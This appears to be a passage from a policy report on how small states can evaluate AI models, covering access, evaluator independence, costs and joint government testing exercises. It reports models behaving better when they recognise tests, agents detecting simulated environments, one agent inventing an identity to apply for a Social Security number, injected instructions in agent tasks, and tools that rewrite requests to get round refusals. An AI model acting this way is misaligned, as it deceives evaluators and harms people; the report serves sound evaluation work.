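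## Getting access to models, computing power and test software

Even a well-trained team can test a closed model only as far as the developer allows. Computing power and software are easier to obtain. For most of the tests a small state would want to run, they cost less than the staff who write the prompts and mark the answers.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What testers can do | A question it can answer | What stays hidden |
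|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface (black-box) | Send requests and read answers, like any customer | Does the service refuse fraud requests in Kiswahili? | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Interface with safeguards relaxed | Send the same requests to a version that refuses less | How much could the model help someone who got past its defences? | Why the model answers as it does |
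| White-box | Read or alter the model's internal workings, or train it further | Does the model recognise that this is a test? | How the filters around the model behave in daily use |
| Before release | Any of the above, some weeks early | Should the developer add safeguards or wait? | Changes made after the test |

The public interface is enough for the central bank's fraud test, since most fraudsters would use it too. But developers often sell the same model as both a chat app and an interface for programmers, and the app may add hidden instructions, filters and web search. A team that tests only the programmers' interface may get results that do not apply to the app.

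Refusals are harder to interpret, because staff testing the model from outside cannot always tell whether it was unable or unwilling to write a message. A version with relaxed safeguards would help them tell. The distinction matters more for biological weapons than for text messages, because a government needs to know what an attacker would gain by getting past the refusals.

White-box access, which lets testers examine and alter a model's internals, helps with models that behave well because they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that this behaviour undermines the assessments required under European and Californian law. Black-box testers can only look for signs of test recognition in the transcript. White-box testers can also look for the internal activity that accompanies it, suppress that activity, and see whether the model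 then behaves worse. These methods are still experimental, and few people can use them well.

Access before release is defined only by when it is given, so a developer can combine it with any other type of access. It is most valuable to a government that can delay a launch or persuade the developer to delay it. A small state probably can't do either, but a few weeks' warning would still let it tell its banks what to expect.

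### Who gets access now, and on what terms

Anyone with a payment card in a country the developer serves can use the public interface, but the developer's terms may forbid the requests that a safety test needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of evaluation in Africa and in the Network, points out that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. A government team should therefore get the developer's written permission before running a test such as sending a thousand requests for help with fraud.

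Developers also run schemes for outside researchers. Anthropic offers free credits for safety research, and Google and Microsoft have academic cloud programmes open to applicants in Africa. These schemes mainly pay for more of the same access. A team with $5,000 in credits can send more requests than one with $50, but both see only the model's responses. Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partial control over a test's resources, because the provider can withdraw them.

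Developers provide model versions with relaxed safeguards mostly to a few government institutes and specialist evaluators, under private agreements. Some also let vetted organisations in cybersecurity or biomedicine apply for less restricted models. A national CSIRT might qualify where a new AI institute would not, which is another reason to combine the two.

A handful of organisations, mainly American, get the deepest access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right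 to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on it.

Any state that relies on foreign results should look for a statement like that, because it at least shows that the evidence exists and that somebody outside the company has examined it. Readers still cannot check the reasoning, and METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

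This kind of access is growing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also takes the companies' commitments as given and discusses how to make the results useful.

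The companies' commitments are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which in practice lets the developer decide when that is. A state without legal powers to demand access has to offer something in return for it.

New teams would do better to ask developers for small things first, such as a named contact for reporting failures, permission to send harmful requests, a higher limit on requests per minute, and notice when the model behind a service changes. None of these requires the company to trust the team with secrets. A state with good local-language results might later ask for a version of the model with relaxed safeguards, or ask an institute that already has one to run the state's requests on it.

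White-box access to a closed model is a much bigger request. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outsiders need it to find hidden weaknesses. It also calls for layered defences against insiders and cyberattacks, because anyone who copied the parameters would have the whole model. A ministry that cannot yet secure basic systems such as email should not expect to get this access and probably should not seek it.

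Some models are unavailable to almost everyone. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A state that relies on public access could never test a model kept internal, even if the developer used it every day.

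### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum requirements for a credible outside test. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI models, founded and chairs the forum. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio among the other founding members, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

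According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally have access to its internals. An arrangement in which the developer approves a list of questions in advance would not meet that minimum. An ordinary paid account may be enough, as long as the developer's terms allow the test.

The evaluator also needs enough computing power for exploration and repeated attempts. Testers whose budget covers only the final run would tend to underestimate what the model can do.

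Evaluators also need enough time to test a model, and small teams will often find this condition the hardest to meet. If a developer offers five days of access before a launch, a large institute can assign 20 people to the work, but a team of ten that has to find native speakers of five languages will still be recruiting them when the model comes out.

Analytic autonomy means the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. A developer may correct factual mistakes or protect secrets, but it should not choose the questions or soften the conclusions. Under AEF-1, the evaluator should also be transparent about its methods so that others can judge the result.

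The remaining conditions concern independence. The evaluator must not be under the organisational or financial control of the company whose system it is testing, and must disclose its conflicts of interest. One question on the checklist is whether anyone involved in the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these last conditions are far too weak. The employment question covers only jobs held at the same time, so it misses someone who left the company last month or is waiting for an offer from it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The rule on control covers the company under test but not its rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, an interpretability firm, as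 an embedded assessor, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still held it, but would not bar the arrangement.

These examples don't show that anyone changed a finding, and METR's report did disclose the talks about jobs. But the criticism of the checklist is sound, and a new institute could fix the fault by adding a paragraph to its rules. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. An institute could ask its staff about jobs, consultancy and shares over the same period, and about any offer they are considering. This would matter a lot in a small country, where the best-paid job for a good evaluator may be at one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

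Bak-Coleman also argues that the AEF-1 checklist cannot deal with how the hope of future access influences evaluators. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and disclosure rules cannot remove it. That reason is weaker when the team also runs tests that need no invitation.

AI Evaluator Forum's later *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further for evaluators who work inside companies. It says that their organisations should have no other significant business with frontier labs and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, which a partner state could cite to argue for including people who know its languages.

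Officials can use AEF-1 to judge a foreign report, and a new team can attach the checklist to its own reports. It does not help anyone get access. As Adan and colleagues observe, the standard presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to assess.

### What open-weight models make possible

A team can avoid most of these negotiations by testing open-weight models. The team can keep a copy on its own computers and repeat a test next year on exactly the same model. Welfare records and sensitive requests don't have to leave the country, and no company can close the team's account for asking something forbidden.

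The team can also run white-box tests without anybody's permission. It can train a copy of the model to stop refusing and measure what it can then do. It can examine whether the model internally recognises a harmful request in Hausa but fails to act on that recognition, as the work on 23 languages described earlier did. It can also find out how little extra training a local company would need to break the safeguards by accident, which is useful if ministries plan to adapt such models for their own services.

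The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

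The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier. A team that studies hacking should plan on the longer figure. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap may be larger than any of these numbers.

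Running the largest models locally can take more than one server. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640. The team would need two such servers or would have to compress the model, which can change how it behaves. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, though prices vary, 100 hours on the two servers' 16 chips would cost $4,800.

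Gemma 4 31B is much easier to run. Its 31 billion parameters take 62 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one chip, so the same 100 hours cost $300. Models of this size are probably the best starting point for a small team, because they are affordable to test and local companies are likely to use them. Many researchers lack access to even one chip, though. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

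Many companies also host open-weight models and charge for each request. This is cheaper than renting chips, but the team again has only black-box access, and the host may have compressed the model or added filters.

Open weights do not show what a model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A team therefore can't check whether its test questions were in a model's training data, so it is safer to write new questions and keep them private.

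### What open-weight tests cannot show about closed models

Some conclusions about open models also apply to closed ones. If an open model can write a convincing fraud message in Kiswahili, a closed model with higher general scores probably can too, unless it refuses.

When an open model fails at a task, a newer closed model may still succeed, and governments worry most about the months before open models catch up. Test results on safeguards carry over even less well, because safeguards vary so much from one company's model to another's.

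A closed service also includes safeguards outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on new accounts, and staff who look for abuse. Tests on open-weight models cannot measure these safeguards or show whether a particular closed model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A state therefore needs to test both, using open models to study ability and test methods, and the public interface to study the services its citizens use.

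### Inspect and Moonshot

A team doesn't need to write its own software to run these tests. In May 2024, the British institute released Inspect, a free framework written in the programming language Python. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of requests, a solver that determines how the model works through each one, and a scorer that marks the result.

For the bank's fraud test, the dataset would be a spreadsheet of 300 requests. The solver could be a single instruction to send each request to the model, and the scorer would have a second model grade each answer against the rubric. To test another company's model, the engineer changes one setting and runs the test again. Inspect saves every exchange, and native speakers can read the transcripts in a viewer without touching the code.

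Inspect can also test agents, but the team has to build a closed-off environment, usually with a tool called Docker, so that the agent can run programs without reaching real systems. This takes considerably more skill. A competent Python programmer could probably rerun a published question-and-answer test within days, but would need weeks or months to build a good environment for agents.

Moonshot is test software from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which a government agency set up, and dates from May 2024. It has a web interface and tools for programmers. Users choose a set of ready-made tests, called a "cookbook", connect a model and get a report with scores. In the red-teaming mode, where people try to provoke harmful answers, users can send the same request to several models, compare the answers side by side, and use attack modules that automatically rewrite the request to get round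 a refusal.

Someone with technical skills has to install Moonshot and connect the models, but after that a linguist or a fraud investigator can use most of it without programming. It suits a week of exploratory work with people from a bank or a police force. Inspect is better for a test that the team will adapt and repeat for years.

Neither platform can check whether a team's requests are realistic or its rubric makes sense. Ready-made tests are especially tempting because they produce a professional-looking report in an afternoon, but that report may be in the wrong language and about the wrong country's laws. The team should keep its own requests and human marks in plain files that any software can read, so it can change platforms later.

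### What a question-and-answer test costs

Suppose a team writes 1,000 requests, each in five languages, and sends every version to three models five times. That makes 1,000 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 75,000 runs. If people check a tenth of the answers at three minutes each, they need 7,500 × 3 = 22,500 minutes, or 375 hours.

Companies charge for models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The cost of a set of runs is

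cost = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The budget below assumes 400 tokens in each request and 800 in each answer. Two of the models, Llama 4 Scout and MiMo-V2.5, are open-weight and run on a hosted service. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists their input prices as $0.10 and $0.14 per million tokens, respectively. The other rates are assumptions that a team should replace with its own quotations: $0.50 per million output tokens for the open models, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for a closed model, and $15 an hour for native speakers. The same closed model does the automated marking, which uses 1,700 input tokens and 200 output tokens per answer.

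| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two hosted open-weight models | 50,000 runs | $22 |
| One closed model | 25,000 runs | $550 |
| Automated marking | 75,000 answers | $1,013 |
| Correcting translations, at five minutes each | 4,000 requests, 333 hours | $5,000 |
| Checking a tenth of the answers by hand | 7,500 answers, 375 hours | $5,625 |
| Total | | About $12,200 |

The models account for only 13 percent of the total, so a donor that offers only free credits would pay for the cheapest part of the work. The budget leaves out the salaries of the people who design the test, which could easily exceed the total in the table.

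Several factors could raise the models' share. Many models reason at length before they answer, and developers usually charge for this reasoning as output. An extra 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer would add $3,125 to the closed model's bill. Models also split text in less-used languages into more tokens. If one of the five languages needs three times as many tokens as the others, the whole model bill rises by 40 percent. Adan and colleagues add that providers charge in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency can disrupt a budget halfway through a project.

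The easiest way to save money is to cut the repeats of each request from five to two. Repeats show how much a model's answers vary, but they are not independent pieces of evidence, because the request stays the same. Suppose a model complies with 40 percent of requests in one language, and half of the variation comes from differences between requests and half from chance. With five repeats, the standard error is √(0.12/1,000 + 0.12/5,000), or 1.2 percentage points, and with two it rises only to 1.3. The cut would reduce the hand-checking from 375 hours to 150.

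Repeating a test is more useful when the team studies safeguards, because an attacker can also try again. A model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of complying at least once in five attempts.

According to a summary by UK AISI, a French paper on evaluation with limited resources recommends that evaluators first establish which decision the test should inform. If a ministry will buy one of two models and both have to work in two languages, the team can drop the remaining model and the other three languages. With two repeats, this leaves 1,000 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8,000 runs and 40 hours of checking, which one person could do in just over a week.

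### Why long agent tasks cost so much more

To find the limits of the best AI agents, evaluators need tasks that would take an expert several days. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers evaluators can check. The horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months.

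METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a collection of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that each model typically attempts each task eight times, so testing one model takes about 1,800 runs. That is far fewer than 75,000, but each run can be very long.

An agent usually rereads much of its earlier work at every step. A run of 200 steps that reads an average of 50,000 tokens per step uses 10 million input tokens. At $5 per million, those tokens cost $50, about as much as 2,300 of the closed model's answers in the budget above. The full set of runs would cost more than $90,000 for one model. Discounts for repeated text could reduce this a lot, while longer tasks would raise it.

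People are expensive here too, because evaluators pay specialists to attempt each task to find out how long it takes a person. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, the specialists would work for at least 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. That is more than eight times as many hours as the hand-checking in the question-and-answer test, at a far higher hourly rate.

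AI models cannot yet take over the work of designing evaluations. METR asked models to invent new ones, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A small team can sensibly use a model to draft variations on a fraud message or write routine code for Inspect, but somebody who knows the subject still has to decide what to test.

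A state without a frontier lab should leave the longest agent tasks to organisations like METR. It can still write short tasks about its own institutions. One could test whether an agent that handles a citizen's tax return can be tricked into sending the refund to somebody else. Few foreign evaluators would know what that tax office's forms look like, but a local official could do such a task in 20 minutes, so the team could establish a human baseline in an afternoon.

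## Testing models jointly with other governments

Governments can also share the cost of a test by running it together. They have mostly done so through the Network, whose members have published reports on three joint testing exercises, in which several members designed, ran and analysed tests together. The members wrote openly about what went wrong, so even a state that never joins the Network can learn from the reports.

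### The Network and its members

The Network has had the same ten members since it began in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the name and put more emphasis on the science of measurement. The United Kingdom became the coordinator.

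In the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the AI minister presented this work as a way to build public trust in the technology. The American account is more openly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with founding the Network, and says the institute takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A new member should expect some of its partners to bring foreign-policy aims to technical meetings.

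Since San Diego, the Network has mainly published guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the practices members had agreed on by February 2026, such as saying what is being tested before starting, describing methods well enough for others to repeat them, and considering several languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose about tests for dangerous abilities.

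In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guide described earlier. It covers only existing tests and does not explain how to build a new test or how to test agents, so it is of limited help to a team that wants to write fraud requests in its own language to test a model. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members planned to work on agents next.

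China, India and all of Latin America are outside the Network. Kenya is its only member in Africa, and Singapore is its only member in Southeast Asia. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports that China and Brazil were among 29 countries that signed an agreement in July 2026 to found another body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The organization's aims include joint research, but it is unclear whether it will test models.

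The Network's announcements describe its members as government bodies but set out no criteria or procedure for joining, and it seems to have admitted no new members since it began. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Singapore designated an existing university centre as its institute, so a candidate may not need to create a new one.

Outsiders can still take part indirectly. Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside organisations whose researchers helped with the multilingual exercise. A member could presumably invite speakers of a neighbour's language in the same way. Singapore has put the exercise's questions online, so any state can translate and run them itself.

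The Network cannot order developers to do anything, although the EU's AI Office has such powers within the EU. None of the Network's announcements gives members a right to access models before release or promises them computing power. As far as the reports show, all three exercises tested models that were already on the market.

### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, before the Network's first meeting. They wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same result. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension (including some unanswerable questions) and general knowledge in 14 languages. These tests have little to do with safety, and the institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for the leading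 models.

At first they could not. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first attempt (percent correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

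The differences in the mathematics results came from the software that extracted each answer from the model's text, and from limits on how much the model could write. The teams found this only by exchanging code and reading the transcripts together. If Singapore had run the test alone, it might well have published the figure of 89.9 percent.

The reading scores differed because the teams gave the model different instructions. The American team let it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the others used basic instructions. None of these approaches is wrong, but if a regulator had required a score of 80, the model would have passed on the American team's result but not on the British team's.

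The American institute ran the general knowledge test, on which the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. But the prompt's reasoning examples were all in English, so the test may have caused part of the gap. The institutes concluded that native speakers should help next time.

### The 2025 multilingual exercise

The next exercise, which ran up to February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. The language part used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The full English set had 699 requests: 251 designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property (including copyright), violent crime and non-violent crime.

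Members translated more than 6,000 requests, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore, which led the work with Japan, ran all ten languages on its Moonshot platform and had a third model mark the answers. It then sent the answers and a marking guide to colleagues who knew the languages. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

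On average, people judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Both models did worst on requests meant to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these requests.

Vij and colleagues also describe a failure that appeared in many languages: the model warned that something was illegal or unethical, then helped anyway. In one test, a model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. It explained what kind of hair was needed and recommended consulting a lawyer. The automated marker accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human marker did not.

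Some scores are hard to interpret. On one question set, some models answered Japanese requests in English 62 percent of the time, so a "Japanese" safety score may partly measure how the model behaves in English. French and English markers also sometimes disagreed about answers with nearly the same content, because only one thought the details were enough to act on. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content.

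The exercise had several admitted faults. The results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few markers. Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one changed their mind when marking the same answer again. The Japanese team pointed out that markers could see which model had written an answer and what the software had decided, and either could have influenced them. Many translations were also too literal. Some kept English names in non-English text, and others referred to Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere would probably not know.

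### The July 2025 exercise on agents

The Network called its third exercise the largest it had run. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Network published the results to accompany its meeting in Vancouver.

For fraud and leaks, members adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and translated them from English into eight other languages. They also translated 132 imitation software tools, which let an agent appear to send an email or move money without doing so. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others made a harmless request but hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent would read. The rest made harmless requests that could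 go wrong, such as sending information to a person when two contacts had the same name. The agent could pass that task by asking which one the user meant.

One agent used a large closed model and passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46 percent. The other used a smaller open-weight model and passed between 14 and 35 percent, averaging 23 percent. These rates are far below those for chat in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks also differed.

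However, many of the failures were not dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canadian staff who marked the Farsi results noticed that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because the agents could not operate the translated tools. The staff expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their ability in the language improves. A state that tests today's agents in a less-used language should therefore record whether each agent refused a task or was unable to complete it.

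Seah and colleagues also report problems with the test itself. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. In English, the closed model showed signs at least twice of having detected that the environment was simulated, and the open model did so at least five times. One agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and described all of this as an exercise.

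For the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models 119 puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They allowed ten attempts at each puzzle and varied the settings. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely changed the success rate.

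Faults in the test environment appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle directed the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. The agents could have solved many of the affected puzzles another way, but the faults probably still made their scores too low. The report is also inconsistent about which model got worse when the testers made its output more random, naming Model E in the analysis but Model F in the summary.

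Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise when they searched in October 2026. The latest public results are therefore more than a year old, and a ministry should not use them to judge the models now on sale, though the lessons about method are much less outdated.

### Who did which part of the work

The reports credit so many countries that it is easy to miss how differently they took part. Adan and colleagues used the published documents to record what each member did in each exercise. They ended up with 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. For each record, they noted whether the institute led, designed something new, or only translated, marked and analysed, and whether it ran any models.

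| Member | Ran models (out of exercises with a documented role) | Led | Designed new parts without leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
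| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

A lead institute directs an exercise or one of its parts. Members ran models in all eight cases where they led, but in only five of the 14 documented roles where they did not. So the institutes that set the rules usually also controlled the computers and model access that the test needed.

Kenya's role grew between the two later exercises. In the multilingual exercise, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the agent exercise, they also wrote the ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Kenya and France were the only members that contributed new tasks without leading. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guide, and the reports do not mention Kenya running a model.

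The documents mention none for Canada either. Canadian staff translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for both languages and helped to study the hacking transcripts. Canada is rich and has excellent AI researchers, so a lack of money cannot fully explain who ran the models. One institute may have run everything because that was efficient, and Canada may have been content with that. Kenya may have been content too, or it may have had no suitable computers; the documents cannot show which.

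The records have other gaps. The pilot report names only its three leads, so the seven other records for that exercise are blank. Lead institutes probably describe their own work more fully than other people's, and some roles may have gone unrecorded. Even official accounts differ. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Japan among the leaders of the agent exercise, whereas Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor that ran no models. The counts also don't measure how much work each role involved.

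The table is still a useful guide to what a new member should ask for. France and South Korea did not lead, but they ran their own variations with different models or settings. A team with one rented chip could do something similar by rerunning the tasks in its own language on a small open-weight model. It would learn how to run the test as well as mark it.

### Why automated scoring needs checking in each language

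In the fraud and leaks part of the agent exercise, the two models that marked the results disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model and the language. Kiswahili was one of the three worst languages, and Singapore's institute was in charge of the scoring. Adan and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the division of work caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice a bad mark had little control over the marking system.

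An unreliable scorer can get the overall result badly wrong even if it seems fairly accurate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in Kiswahili and 50 of them, or 5 percent, are unsafe. The scorer catches 70 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It therefore flags 35 unsafe answers and 95 safe ones, and reports that 13 percent are unsafe. In general,

reported share = true share × share of unsafe answers caught + (1 − true share) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

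Now suppose the scorer is more accurate in English, where it catches 90 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flags only 2 percent of safe ones. With the same true rate of 5 percent, it would report 6.4 percent. A minister would hear that the model was twice as dangerous in Kiswahili as in English, although the true rates were the same.

Software can also undercount unsafe answers. The Japanese team compared human and software judgments of 400 answers from each of the two models in the multilingual exercise. For one model, people found 81 unsafe answers and the software caught 41 of them. For the other, people found 30 and the software caught 11. The software flagged no answers that people had judged safe, so the unsafe rates it reported were about 10 and 3 percent, compared with 20 and 7.5 percent by human count.

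The overall rate of disagreement is a poor test of a scorer when most answers are safe, because software can agree with people most of the time by accepting almost everything. For the second model, the software missed nearly two-thirds of the unsafe answers, yet it disagreed with people about safety in only 19 of 400 cases, or just under 5 percent. Kiswahili was among the four languages with no more than 5 percent disagreement in the multilingual exercise, but that is weak evidence that the scoring there was sound.

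If a team knows a scorer's error rates, it can in theory work backwards to the true share:

true share = (reported share − share of safe answers wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of unsafe answers caught − share of safe answers wrongly flagged)

In the Kiswahili example this gives (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 5 percent. But the team has to estimate the error rates from hand-marked answers. With 200 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 6 to 14 percent. The formula gives a true share of 11 percent at the low end and a negative share at the high end, so the correction is almost useless with a sample of that size.

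It would be better for native speakers to check all 130 flagged answers and a random 200 of the other 870. They would find the 35 unsafe answers among the flagged ones and probably three or four in the sample, which suggests about 15 among the 870 that the scorer passed. The estimated total would be about 50, which matches the true number. Checking these 330 answers at three minutes each would take about 17 hours.

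The team has to repeat this in every language and for each new kind of test, because a scorer that works on chat may fail on agents. The markers should not see the software's decision before making their own. The Network made that change between its second and third exercises, after the complaint from Japan.

### What members could share, and why they hold back

Besides running joint exercises, institutes can help each other by sharing results, methods and warnings from their own work. At the Network's first meeting, members committed to share research findings, domestic test results, ways of interpreting those results and technical tools, but only "as appropriate".

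*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) tries to make that phrase more precise by sorting information by how much good and damage it could do if it spread. The paper considers British and American interests, so the column below on what a small state would gain is an inference.

| Information | What a small state would gain | Main reason to hold back | Thurnherr's advice |
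|---|---|---|---|
| Test software, standards, lessons from running an institute | Months of work saved | Very little | Share by default |
| Test results, once the model is on sale | A guide to which models to check locally | The developer may object | Decide case by case |
| Detailed ways to draw out dangerous abilities | The ability to repeat a test | An attacker could use them | Decide case by case |
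| Test results or model access before release | Time to warn banks and hospitals | Leaks to commercial or foreign rivals | Withhold from the Network |
| Reports of security breaches at AI companies | Warning that someone may have stolen a model | A leak would expose the company's weak points | Withhold from the Network |

Most of what Thurnherr proposes sharing by default is already public, including Inspect and the Network's guidance. The last three rows contain most of the information that a state without a frontier lab cannot get elsewhere.

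Institutes have strong commercial reasons to hold back information because most of them depend on companies' goodwill. A developer that gives the British institute an early model may not want its details to reach nine other members, some of which have AI industries of their own. Araujo and colleagues make the same point, and add that sensitive information could leak from each extra recipient. Companies that lost trust in the institute could give it less, leaving it less to share with anyone. Their goodwill would matter less if governments gained the legal power to demand access.

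Governments have security reasons to limit what they share even when no company objects. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, evaluators have to find the prompts that bring out its best answers, and those prompts would be just as useful to an attacker. Results can be risky to share even without the method, since attackers may use them to choose which model to steal or which kind of attack to try. Rivalry between states makes governments more cautious still, and the United States seems very unlikely to send early results to a partner whose systems it considers insecure.

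According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute has proposed a compromise in which evaluators are as open as they can be about a test's aim and method, but withhold dangerous material such as biological or cyber test questions and successful ways round safeguards. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of the training data of later models.

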